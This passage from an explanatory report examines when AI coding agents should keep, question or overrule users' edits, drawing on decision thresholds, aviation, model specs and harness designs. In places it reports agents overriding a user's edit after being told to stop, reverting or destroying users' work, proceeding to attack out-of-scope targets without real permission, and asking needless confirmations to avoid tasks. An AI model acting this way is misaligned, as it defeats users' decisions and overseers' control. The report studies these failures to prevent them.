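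Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more general versions. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is the best choice only when the human is perfectly rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where deference would be wrong. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

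Unlike a toddler, the programmer with the timeout can judge the setting well, because she knows how long her reports take. An agent that has never run one should not be very confident that 30 is better. In this model, an agent that is more confident than its evidence justifies is dangerous because it will overrule people who are more reliable than it is. But designers can't fix this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because then it couldn't pick out useful actions to propose.

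In the basic game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the human and the AI system different information. A rational AI system in this game always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less-informed one. In most real cases, each side knows something the other doesn't. The programmer knows about her large reports, while the agent may have read the server's code and found that it closes every connection after 40 seconds. Neither can choose the right timeout without the other's information, so a message from either is more useful than a guess about the other's competence.

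### Letting people mark what they mean

A system has less to infer if people can mark a change as deliberate while they are making it. *Uncertain Text Entry on Mobile Devices* (Weir, Pohl and colleagues, 2014) describes a touchscreen keyboard that gives a tap more weight when the user presses harder. Pressing harder is like narrowing the bell curve around each key. Halving the curve's width would raise the odds in favour of a perfectly centred tap from the earlier 23 to 1 to roughly 270,000 to 1, so a language model could hardly ever override it. Someone typing the name Seren could keep it by pressing firmly. In the researchers' tests, this control reduced the amount of text people had to correct by hand and increased their typing speed.

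Pressing harder takes the user almost no effort, and the system can detect it as she makes the change. But people do this only when they expect trouble, such as when typing a word they know the keyboard tends to correct, and they sometimes forget. A hard press is therefore much stronger evidence that a change was deliberate than a normal press is that it was an accident.

Wikipedia's ORES scoring service used one model to estimate whether an edit was damaging and another to estimate whether its author had made it in good faith. Volunteers had labelled past edits on both points to train the models. A newcomer who adds a true fact but breaks the layout of a table, for example, has made a damaging edit in good faith. An editor who sees both scores can repair the table, keep the fact and write a friendly message, whereas a single "bad edit" score would encourage them to revert the edit. Good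 faith is different from deliberateness, though, because vandals also make their changes on purpose.

Mistaking a newcomer for a vandal can drive the newcomer away as well as lose the edit. Wikipedia's bots can revert suspected vandalism within seconds, and other tools let volunteers do so with a click. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) found in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* that Wikipedia had come to reject a larger share of well-meaning newcomers' contributions, and that those who were rejected were less likely to stay. They identified the automated tools as part of the cause. Some of those newcomers might have left anyway, but the finding is a reason to count the possible loss of contributors, as well as the lost work, among the harms of a wrong reversion.

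### The same behaviour can fit different goals

Suppose the programmer has now typed 60 twice, and the odds are 72 to 1 that she meant it. She may know that large reports take 45 seconds and want them to finish. Or she may want the program to give up quickly and wrongly believe that the setting is in tenths of a second. She would have typed 60 twice in either case, so the repetition makes a slip unlikely but doesn't show which goal she has.

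Shah and colleagues' algorithm had a small version of this problem. When Alice had put a battery into the toy train, the algorithm inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because either preference would have left nearly the same scene.

Any account of a person's behaviour combines a goal with some idea of how well she pursues it. Someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and gets everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to tell such cases apart. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) summarises the formal result that, without normative assumptions, nobody can learn both an agent's preferences and its level of rationality by observing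 it.

People make such assumptions all the time, for instance that a colleague who saves a file usually meant to save it. The 0.9 and 0.05 in the odds calculation are also assumptions about how reliably people carry out their intentions. Estimating them from a log of edits requires asking a sample of users which changes they meant, and some users will misremember or defend a slip as a decision.

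## When should an assistant leave a change alone, ask about it or overrule it?

Whether an assistant should leave a change alone, ask about it or overrule it depends on how likely the change is to be an accident, how much each kind of error would harm the user, and how much trouble it is for her to answer a question. If an agent is 80% sure that the programmer meant to set the value to 60, it can reasonably leave the value alone when the worst result is a slow download, but not when a wrong value would delete customers' records.

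*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, made this choice. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step.) When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

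### Comparing the three options

Horvitz first compares acting with doing nothing. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Let W be the loss if the system acts when the user didn't want it to, and M the loss if it does nothing when the user did. On average, acting costs (1 − p)·W and doing nothing costs p·M. The two are equal at

p* = W / (W + M)

and the system should act only if p is higher than this. (Horvitz works with the values of the four possible outcomes instead of losses, which gives the same threshold.)

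The assistant can also ask. A question is usually better for the user than an unwanted action, but worse than the assistant doing the right thing without asking. Asking therefore tends to be best when the assistant is moderately confident that the user wants it to act. This creates two thresholds instead of one, the first between leaving the change alone and asking about it, and the second between asking and overruling it.

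For a reversion, p is the probability that the user's change was an accident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she needs 4 minutes to find and fix a typing error the agent leaves in place, and 1 minute to answer a question. If the agent undoes a deliberate change, she needs 16 minutes to discover this, work out why it happened and restore her value.

| Option | If the change was an accident | If it was deliberate | Average cost |
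|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 4 | 0 | 4p |
| Undo it | 0 | 16 | 16(1 − p) |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leaving the change has a lower expected loss than asking when 4p < 1, so the agent should leave it when p is below 0.25. Undoing it has a lower expected loss than asking when 16(1 − p) < 1, so the agent should undo it when p is above 0.9375. Between those two values, the agent should ask.

An agent that couldn't ask would switch from leaving the change to undoing it at p = 16/20 = 0.8. At that point either choice has an expected loss of 3.2, so asking a question with a loss of 1 reduces the expected loss by 2.2. If the loss from asking were more than 3.2, a question would never be worth asking.

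If four in five hand-made changes to configuration values are deliberate, p is 0.2 for the programmer's timeout. The expected loss is then 0.8 from leaving the 60, 1 from asking and 12.8 from undoing it, so the agent should leave the value alone without asking. If she has already put the 60 back once, p is little more than 1% and a question would only annoy her.

### What moves the limits

Changing any of the costs moves the limits. The table varies them one at a time.

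| Situation | Leave below | Undo above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting costs | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Undoing destroys the only copy (cost 100) | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| The user sees a notice and can restore her change in a click (cost 2) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| She can restore it in a click but notices the loss one time in ten (cost 14.6) | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| A question interrupts difficult work (cost 3) | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| The agent saves its questions for one message (cost 0.2 each) | 0.05 | 0.99 |
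| One answer in ten is wrong | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The rows on restoring a change show that a backup does little good unless the user finds out that there is something to reverse. If she sees what the agent did and can reverse it in a click, the agent can act on a probability of just over one half. If the agent keeps the same backup but doesn't tell her, and she notices one reversion in ten, the average harm from a wrong reversion is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 16 = 14.6. The agent then needs almost as high a probability as it would without a backup.

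Because questions interrupt the user, the agent should ask less often, and in most of the cases where it would otherwise have asked, it should leave the change alone. Horvitz similarly argues that unwanted actions do more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the system should be more certain before acting. But a rushed user loses more if the system fails to help, so the system then needs less certainty to act.

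The timing of a question also affects how much it disrupts the user. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they asked for LookOut's scheduling help. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut could delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading. A coding agent could likewise wait for a natural break in the programmer's work before asking about a timeout, provided it leaves the value unchanged in the meantime.

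The last row covers users who answer carelessly. If one answer in ten is wrong in either direction, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.1 × (4p + 16(1 − p)), and the range of p in which asking is the best choice shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.91. Someone who gets forty questions a day may start clicking "yes" without reading them, so frequent questions can become more burdensome and less informative.

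An agent that asks also needs a default in case the user doesn't answer. LookOut withdrew its question after a while, but waited longer if the user seemed likely to want help. With the starting costs, leaving a change is better than undoing it whenever p is below 0.8. So for most of the range in which an agent should ask, it should leave the change in place if it gets no answer.

When a system is unsure, Horvitz also recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent that doubts a timeout can leave the 60 in the file and mention its doubt in its final message.

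### The cost of too many questions

For a while, published tests of AI agents mainly measured whether the agents asked for confirmation often enough. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that the agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that called for confirmation, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate. For critical actions such as payments, the figure was at least 99.9%. But an agent could score 100% on such a test by asking before every click, which would make it too annoying to use.

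OpenAI has since begun to look for the opposite fault. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours the company tracks in conversations resembling ordinary use, and notes that earlier research had found it in GPT-5.1 Thinking. In July 2026 OpenAI added a test for an agent that asks permission when the task is already clear and no policy requires a question. OpenAI describes this behaviour as a way of avoiding the task. The test measures whether a second model can detect the behaviour from the agent's written reasoning, so it doesn't show how often users encounter it.

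In the forum thread *Constantly asking for permission*, a developer complains that an agent that used to work by itself now keeps asking them to confirm things they have already confirmed. Such a question takes the developer's time and cannot help, because the agent already has the answer.

A well-chosen question can save far more time than it takes. Analytics Vidhya's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an OpenAI demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol spent about 13 minutes building a personal career website, while the newer Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which career the user was moving into. If answering takes a minute and a wrong guess wastes 13, asking saves time on average when the assistant would guess wrong more than about one time in 13.

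The same readiness to ask can be a nuisance elsewhere. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that Astra may stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on, and suggests instructions that make it more independent. One tells the model that it doesn't need permission for reversible tasks, and that it should finish the work it is already authorised to do before asking, so that the user approves a concrete result. That would suit the programmer. If she sees a short list of changed lines before the agent finishes, she can spot that 60 has become 30 without a separate question.

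Another suggested instruction puts users' edits at more risk because it lets the model resolve merge conflicts by itself, unless the step is clearly destructive or irreversible. A merge conflict arises when two sets of changes affect the same lines, so resolving it can mean choosing whose edit to keep. Git may still have the discarded version, so the choice is reversible in principle, but somebody has to notice the mistake first. A developer who adds the instruction to reduce interruptions may not realise that it also lets the model make these choices.

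A question delays the work less if the agent can keep working while it waits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can continue in Codex with whatever doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but holds off on consequential decisions. Whether that protects the timeout depends on whether the model treats changing it as consequential. It may not, because the change is to a single number, even though it could make a large report fail.

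How much users gain from answering an assistant's questions also depends on the model. In OpenAI's workplace tests, adding the policy on when to ask for confirmation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% of cases, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. That is 108 fewer per 1,000 cases for Sol and 4 fewer for Astra. If the policy led each model to ask in a third of cases (an invented figure), Sol's users would answer about three questions for each bad outcome avoided, and Astra's more than 80. Answering 80 questions might still be worthwhile to stop an unauthorised payment, but hardly to stop a misplaced calendar entry.

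Asking protects the user only if the agent waits for a real answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges in which it could attack targets outside its task. OpenAI reports that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%).

It also matters who decides when the agent should ask. LookOut let its users specify how bad each outcome would be for them, or set the two thresholds directly. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to follow a confirmation policy, which developers could adjust for computer use but users could not at launch. Users suffer the interruptions and lost work, but the developer estimates how bad these are. A single setting will suit some users badly, as the Nest thermostat's single learning speed did.

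### When a machine overrules a pilot or driver

An agent that overrules its user may treat a change as intentional and still prevent or undo it. Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed for decades about whether a machine should ever have that power.

On an Airbus A320, computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements before anything on the wings or tail moves. In normal operation, they keep the aircraft from stalling, banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding 2.5 g (two and a half times normal gravity), however far the pilot moves the stick. Engineers call this flight-envelope protection. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads in which the aircraft can fly safely.

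The Boeing 777 has protections too, but the pilot can override them. If the aircraft banks past about 35 degrees, the control wheel resists, and a pilot who wants a steeper bank can turn it harder. In terms of the earlier calculation, the resistance works like a question that barely interrupts the pilot. Someone who leaned on the wheel by accident will feel the resistance and let go, while someone who meant to turn needs only a fraction of a second to push harder.

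People who favour hard limits argue that a frightened pilot can easily pull too hard and endanger the passengers. With a hard limit, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once instead of feeling for the edge of a stall. When US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines over New York in 2009, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, which kept the flight-envelope protections working. The NTSB found that this improved the outcome of the landing on the Hudson River, which all 155 people on board survived.

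But a hard limit depends on its sensors and on what its designers foresaw. Just before flight 1549 reached the water, the same protections weakened the captain's commands to raise the nose. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, false readings led an Airbus A330's computers to push the nose down twice during cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, at first with no apparent effect. A faulty sensor also set off MCAS on the 737 MAX.

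The argument from autonomy is that the person who answers for the outcome should have the last word, since she may know something that the designers didn't. A common example is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered with a pull of about 5 g, twice what an A320 would allow. If an aircraft flying at speed v pulls out of a dive at n times normal gravity, it follows a curve with a radius of roughly

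v² / ((n − 1) · g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second, the radius is about 1.0 kilometre at 5 g and 2.7 kilometres at 2.5 g. A hard limit would therefore have cost the crew a good deal of height.

The pull also bent the wings and tore away parts of the tail, so it could have broken up the aircraft instead of saving it. The crew needed it only because the captain, preoccupied with a failing engine, had not kept track of his other instruments. An aircraft with a hard limit on bank might never have rolled into the dive. This weakens the example, and in any case a pilot's autonomy can't settle the question alone when several hundred passengers share the risk.

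European law lets drivers overrule their car's speed assistance, even though speeding endangers other people. Since July 2024, new cars in the European Union have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which compares the car's speed with a limit read from road signs or a digital map. Depending on the manufacturer, a car may warn the driver with sound or vibration, push back through the accelerator pedal or reduce power. The regulation requires that drivers be able to exceed the speed the system prompts and to switch the system off.

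It makes sense to let drivers override a speed-limit system because the system can get the limit wrong. If a camera on a motorway reads a 30 sign meant for an exit road, a driver who couldn't override the system would be in danger from the traffic behind. However, a determined speeder can also press through the system's resistance every time. A hard limit would stop that driver, but it would also make misread signs more dangerous.

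A programmer changing a timeout has little in common with a pilot near a stall. There is usually time to talk to her, she bears much of the consequences of a bad value, and she may know more about her reports than the agent does. Her deliberate change can still be wrong, as the simulated user's edits in SWE-Touch were. She then needs to know the fact she is missing, such as a server limit that makes her timeout of 60 pointless.

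The case for intervening is stronger when a change would seriously harm other people. Suppose the programmer turns off password checks on a service with thousands of customers and tells the agent to release it. The agent can refuse to release the code and explain why, which protects the customers and leaves her edit where she can see it. If it silently restores the checks instead, the customers are safe only until she notices and turns the checks off again, and she learns not to trust the agent's reports of its work.

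### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should handle disagreement. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should point out when a course of action seems mistaken, then respect the final decision of the person it is working for. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. Claude may decline a task, but it should be open about what it isn't doing instead of quietly doing a worse job.

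The constitution also notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so it encourages Claude to find ways to ask while continuing to work, or to make its choices clear and reversible. It advises particular caution before destructive actions, when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. The table of limits likewise advises the agent to ask if undoing a change would destroy the only copy, unless the agent is almost certain.

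The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tells models to raise concerns when a request seems to conflict with the user's goals, but to leave the decision to the user. It asks agents to limit their side effects and to check with the user before taking steps that are costly or hard to reverse. Both documents limit the user's authority. They let the business that deploys a model restrict what it does, and they rule out help with some serious harms, whoever asks.

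For the timeout, the two documents lead to the same behaviour. The agent may tell the programmer that it thinks 30 is safer, but if she wants 60, it leaves the 60 in place.

Publishing a norm doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In most of the runs that Tan and colleagues sampled, Claude Opus 4.8 worked against the user's edit even though the user had told it to stop. Respecting a user's decisions is hard when two of them conflict, as the edit and the request for a working repair did here. The documents' advice to raise concerns still applies, and the obvious way to follow it is to explain the conflict and ask the user which matters more.

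### When the reversal serves someone else

The calculation with p compares consequences for one person, so it can't justify a reversion that serves another party. When an electricity company changes a customer's thermostat during a heatwave, it may be certain that she chose her setting deliberately. It acts because her air conditioning adds to the load on a grid that other people also depend on. The change should then be judged by whether she agreed to it and can opt out.

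In August 2022, about 22,000 customers of Xcel Energy in Colorado couldn't lower the temperature on their smart thermostats for several hours. They had joined a voluntary programme that paid them to let the company adjust their air conditioning when demand was high. Normally they could override an adjustment, but the company had blocked this because of what it called an energy emergency.

The customers had agreed to take part, and a power cut might have harmed far more people. But the customers were used to being able to refuse, and an ill person in a hot house would have most needed to do so. A programme could keep the power to overrule customers in an emergency and still let them declare a medical need, just as a speed-assistance system lets drivers override it when they know the sign is wrong.

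In Texas a year earlier, the problem was almost the reverse. Customers of a similar programme could override the changes, but some said they hadn't realised they had joined. An override helps only if the person knows why the house is getting warmer, because otherwise she may think the thermostat is broken.

Software companies sometimes restore a setting for their own benefit. In July 2015, Chris Beard, chief executive of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publicly complained that upgrading to Windows 10 replaced people's chosen browser with Microsoft's own unless they took extra steps to keep it. Microsoft described the upgrade as simple and said it still gave users a choice. But users had already chosen a browser, and keeping it would have harmed nobody else.

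Europe's speed assistance also undoes a user's choice, since the regulation requires it to come back on each time the car starts. This is easier to defend than the change of browser, because lawmakers adopted the rule openly and it is meant to protect other road users. The drawback is that if the system misreads the same sign on a driver's way to work every day, she has to switch it off again each time, however often she has done so before.

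An AI agent can be in the electricity company's position when an employer's instructions conflict with a user's edit. Anthropic's constitution lets a business restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn Claude against their basic interests. It also says Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from treating revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself.

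Suppose the programmer's employer does cap timeouts at 30 seconds to protect a shared server. The agent can apply the cap and tell her that a company rule required it to replace her 60-second timeout. She can then ask for an exception or run the large reports on another machine. If the agent says nothing, she is likely to change the timeout back and lose it again, or to spend an afternoon looking for a fault in her own work.

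## What do developers do to make assistants keep their users' changes?

Developers can train a model to leave users' changes alone, tell it to in the prompt, or build software that keeps it from overwriting them. Each measure addresses only some of the causes of reversion.

### Training with a simulated user

Coding models learn much of their behaviour by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes training GPT-5-Codex on real coding tasks to follow instructions precisely and to keep running tests until they pass. If nobody else edits the files during such training, any change the model finds is its own, and it loses nothing by removing a change it doesn't recognise. This might explain why OpenAI found Codex models more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits.

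By November 2025, OpenAI had added a simulated user to the training. According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), this user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and OpenAI rewarded the model if it did not revert them. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published that December, and the February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex repeat the description almost word for word.

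GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75 on a test of avoiding destructive actions, against 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI presents the test as a check that training with a simulated user worked, but the models also differ in other ways, and the score had already risen by 0.04 from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.1-Codex. Comparing the same model with and without that training would provide much better evidence.

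OpenAI next trained GPT-5.5, according to the model's April 2026 card, to undo its own changes after a long session while protecting a simulated user's work. OpenAI calls the user's work "implicit", which suggests that nobody told the model which changes were the user's, so it had to keep track of what it had written. The training is aimed at agents that remove a user's files while cleaning up or undo too much with Git. GPT-5.5 was much better than its predecessor at removing only its own work.

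In July 2026, OpenAI replaced its extra cautionary prompts with training for GPT-5.6, so that the model could work more independently without losing the protection. Trained behavior also carries over to harnesses whose developers didn't think to write a rule about users' edits, but those developers can't read or adjust it as they could a line in a prompt.

Rewarding a model for keeping users' edits can also teach it to keep edits that are wrong. Suppose training gives 1 point for finishing the task and b points for leaving the user's edit in place (OpenAI has not published its actual reward). If the edit has nothing to do with the task, the model can earn 1 + b, so it learns to finish the task and leave the edit alone. If the edit blocks the task, the model earns 1 for removing it or b for keeping it, so it learns to remove every blocking edit when b is below 1 and to keep every one when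 b is above 1. No value of b teaches it to keep the correct edits and challenge the wrong ones, because the reward is the same for both.

Developers could get around this by having the simulated user make both kinds of edit, and by rewarding the model for asking when it can't tell them apart. Rewarding extra effort probably wouldn't be enough. When Tan and colleagues planted faulty edits, Claude Opus 4.8 used 38% more tokens than when working alone and lost few repairs, but DeepSeek V4 Pro used 15% more and lost 11 points, and GPT-5.5 used fewer and lost the least. Tan and colleagues recommend that developers work on the more specific skills of detecting that the files have changed, reconciling the edit with the task, and testing the behaviour it affects.

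### Instructions in the prompt

Developers can instruct an assistant to keep users' changes through its prompt, which is quicker to change than the model. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes a full prompt for its coding agent. In it, OpenAI warns the model that the project may contain uncommitted changes and tells it never to revert changes it did not make unless the user explicitly asks. The model should ignore such changes in unrelated files, but if they are in files it has recently touched, it should read them carefully and work out how to build on them. It also must not run `git reset --hard` or `git checkout --` unless the user requests or approves the command.

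These rules cover the programmer's timeout well if she edits it between two requests. The agent wrote the configuration file, so it should read her 60 and work with it. But if she saves the 60 while the agent is building the export feature, another rule applies. When the model notices unexpected changes that it didn't make, it must "STOP IMMEDIATELY" and ask the user how to proceed. That would protect her edit, but it could halt half an hour of work over a number the export feature doesn't use.

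The same prompt also gives the model an opposing instruction, to have a "bias to action" and not end its turn with clarifying questions unless it is "truly blocked". OpenAI tuned the prompt on internal tests partly for this bias, but notes that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. An agent that finds an unexpected 60 therefore has one instruction to stop and another to carry on, and may not always resolve the conflict in the same way.

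Over time, OpenAI has changed the balance between having agents stop to ask the user and having them continue. In February 2026, it announced additional prompting in Codex CLI so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI's later *Using GPT-6.2* suggests prompts for developers whose agents stop too often. Under one of these prompts, the agent stops only for significant changes in the scope of the task, real obstacles, decisions that the user has to make, and irreversible or destructive actions. The list doesn't include unexpected edits, so the agent would stop before replacing the 60 only if it considered the replacement destructive or the user's decision.

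Instructions are one of the few measures that can influence an agent that knows about an edit and judges it wrong. There is some evidence that they work, since adding one sentence was enough to make agents follow the existing code in Xu and Wu's study. But a model can fail to follow an instruction, and the instruction itself can rest on a false assumption. For example, the rule in the Codex prompt is based on the claim that any changes the model didn't make "were made by the user", which is false when several agents share a folder.

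One developer, steipete (2025), wrote rules for that situation in *Agent rules for git*. An agent may revert a file only if it made the change itself or somebody explicitly asks for the revert. If a Git operation leaves the agent unsure about another agent's unfinished work, it must stop and coordinate. The rules protect the same edits as the Codex rule without telling the model who made them.

### Notices that a file has changed

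An agent can follow a rule about other people's edits only if it detects them. Claude Code therefore adds a notice to the conversation when a file that the model has read changes on disk. Copies of the notice published by users attribute the change to the user or a linter (a program that checks code for faults and often corrects them), describe it as intentional, and tell the model not to revert it unless the user asks. The notice also includes some of the changed text, which saves the model from rereading the file.

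The harness usually can't tell who changed the file, let alone whether the change was deliberate. If a clean-up tool deletes an import that the agent has just added, an agent that trusts the notice won't restore it, and the code it writes next will fail. If the programmer types 600 instead of 60, the notice will label the mistake as deliberate.

A second agent makes this worse. Suppose it rewrites the configuration file from an old copy, changing the timeout from the programmer's 60 back to 30. The first agent might have restored the 60, but it receives a notice that the 30 is intentional, which discourages it from doing so.

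A more accurate notice would give the old and new values and name the source only if the harness had identified it. A harness can recognise its own writes and those of any formatter it launched, and a code editor can record what the user typed. For other changes, the harness can mark the source as unknown and instruct the model to check before replacing the value. Even a correct label doesn't guarantee that the model will keep the change. Mediratta and colleagues found more overwriting when agents could see who had made each change.

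Developers also have to decide where in the conversation to put the new information. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, models did best when the harness corrected the old text in place. But OpenAI warns that, from GPT-6.2 onwards, its interface discards some of the model's earlier reasoning when a developer edits an earlier part of the conversation. This can make the answers worse, and the model may use more tokens repeating work. Adding the notice at the end avoids this but leaves the old 30 in the conversation, where the model may copy it. Liu and colleagues tested only other companies' models, so their results don't show which choice is better for GPT-6.2.

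### Refusing to write over a changed file

Software can also prevent an overwrite without relying on the model to heed a notice. When the agent reads a file, the harness records the file's version, for example as a short fingerprint computed from its contents. When the agent tries to write to the file, the harness compares the current version with the recorded one and refuses the write if they differ. Li and colleagues found this check in Claude Code's file-writing tool.

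*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system called STORM that makes such a refusal more useful. Each file has a version number that rises by one with every write. When STORM rejects a write, it returns the file's current contents and a list of what has changed since the agent last read it. In the timeout example, the agent would receive the line with the 60 when it tried to write the 30. STORM then briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work. It is harder to make a person wait for a reservation, because their text editor may not check for one.

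Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several designs for this check, using a database that agents relied on to manage computer systems. One design required the model to state which version of a record it had read. It let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, because models sometimes gave a different version number from the one they had received, and the wrong number could match the changed record. When the surrounding software kept the number instead, the same set of proposals led to no unsafe writes. The models were small, but there is little reason to make any model remember a number that software can store reliably.

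The check and the write also have to happen as a single step, or somebody can change the record in between. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change between the two, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check.

Ordinary file systems usually don't let a tool check a file for changes and write to it in a single step, but a coding tool can make the gap between the two very short. If a user saves a file every five minutes on average, the chance of a save during a gap of a hundredth of a second is about 1 in 30,000.

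The main drawback is false alarms, because many changes, such as a corrected spelling in a comment, don't affect what the agent is about to do. In tests with scripted actions, Zheng and colleagues found that a version check blocked 80% of the writes that would have been safe despite a change. A check on the facts that made an action safe blocked none of them. Agents safely completed 38.1% of all actions with the first check and 74.4% with the second. But somebody has to list the relevant facts in advance, and the second check missed all five of the additional hazards that the researchers left off the list.

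Search-and-replace editing is a simple check of the second kind, because it ignores changes elsewhere in the file. That avoids many false alarms, but the tool won't detect that the agent's new export code depends on a timeout that has changed twenty lines further up.

A check on writes also misses decisions that don't lead to a write. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports a test in which one agent wrote a ticket and later revised it, while a second agent decided how to handle it. In 3 of 100 sessions, the second agent read the original ticket, sent its decision onward and wrote nothing, so the check never ran. A coding agent could similarly read the old value of 30 and advise the programmer that her large reports will fail.

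Refusing outdated writes is strong protection against an agent overwriting a change it hasn't seen, and in the database tests the check itself took about a tenth of a millisecond. But it doesn't stop an agent from deliberately overruling the user. After a refusal, the agent can reread the file, see the 60 and replace it with 30, and the second write will go through.

### Giving each writer a separate copy

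Refused writes become a nuisance when people and agents edit the same files all day. *CoAgent* (2026) describes keeping agents apart by running them one after another or by giving each its own set of files. OpenAI's *Prompting*, part of the Codex documentation, likewise advises against having two threads of work modify the same files. But this protection is very inconvenient for a programmer if she has to stay out of her own files until the agent finishes.

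Developers can also let users and assistants edit any file in separate copies and combine the results later. In the forum thread *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, one reply recommends letting the agent work on its own branch (a separate line of development in Git) and propose its changes from there. Git can also give the branch its own worktree (a separate working directory).

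The usual way to combine two copies is a three-way merge, which compares both with the version they started from. If a line has changed in only one copy, the merge keeps that change. If the line has changed differently in each copy, there is a conflict.

| Starting version | Programmer's copy | Agent's copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
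| 30 | 60 | 45 | Conflict |

In the first row, the agent wrote out the whole file from an old copy, but the 60 is kept. Someone looking only at the two finished copies would see 60 in one and 30 in the other and couldn't tell which was newer. The starting version shows that the agent never changed the line.

A merge works only if its starting version is the one the model actually read. Suppose the harness updates its record after the programmer's edit, so that the starting version contains 60, but the model is still working from the 30 in its conversation. The agent then appears to have changed 60 to 30 and the programmer to have changed nothing, so the merge keeps the 30. Even with the right starting version, a merge protects only edits the agent hasn't seen. If the agent has read the 60 and changes it to 30 anyway, the merge treats this as an ordinary change and keeps it.

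*Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that gives each coding agent a private copy of the project and merges it back in this way. If two writers have changed the same lines incompatibly, the system aborts the whole merge without touching any file and reports the line numbers. It also shows that the checking can be fast. Reading every file in a project of 1,000 files three times took 542 milliseconds, while skipping files with an unchanged size and modification time cut this to 7. (Both details are necessary, because changing 30 to 60 leaves the size of the file as it was.)

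Separate copies take some work to set up. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting*, a Codex worktree inherits only files checked into Git, and may need scripts to install whatever else the project depends on. A worktree normally starts from a commit, so the programmer's uncommitted timeout of 60 may be missing from it. Her own copy is safe, but the agent would then build and test its feature with a timeout of 30.

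A clean merge doesn't guarantee a working program either. *When Agents Collide* (2026), a blog post on merge conflicts between agents, describes two kinds of conflict that Git doesn't detect. In one, the merged code fails to build. In the other, it builds and passes its tests but behaves wrongly. In an example from *CoAgent*, one agent repairs a service that is running a faulty version of its software. Meanwhile, a second agent creates a test copy of the service, using the faulty version it read before the repair. The agents never write to the same object, so there is nothing to merge, but the copy no longer matches the service.

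### Checkpoints and undo

A checkpoint is a saved state of the files that a user can return to. It can limit the damage from a reversion, whatever the cause, if somebody notices the reversion, but it can't prevent one. *Aegis OS* lets an agent save a checkpoint before trying an edit across several files. The checkpoint shares its unchanged data with the original, so it takes up little extra space.

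Checkpoints often miss some changes. Claude Code, for instance, saves checkpoints for edits the model makes with its file-editing tools, but not for files that a shell command changes or deletes. Many of the losses users have reported involved such commands.

Returning to a checkpoint can itself revert a user's changes. Suppose the tool saves a checkpoint, the programmer then changes the timeout to 60, and after that the agent adds the export feature. If she dislikes the feature and restores the checkpoint, she loses her timeout change as well.

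The programmer wants to undo only the agent's work, and a three-way merge can do that too. The starting version is the file just after the agent's write. One side is the file just before that write, and the other is the file as it is now. The merge removes what the agent added, restores what it deleted, and keeps everything the programmer did before or since. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to do this by judgement, and a harness that recorded every write by the agent could do much of it mechanically. Judgement is still necessary if the programmer has since edited the agent's lines, because those lines are now partly her work.

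### Merging while people type

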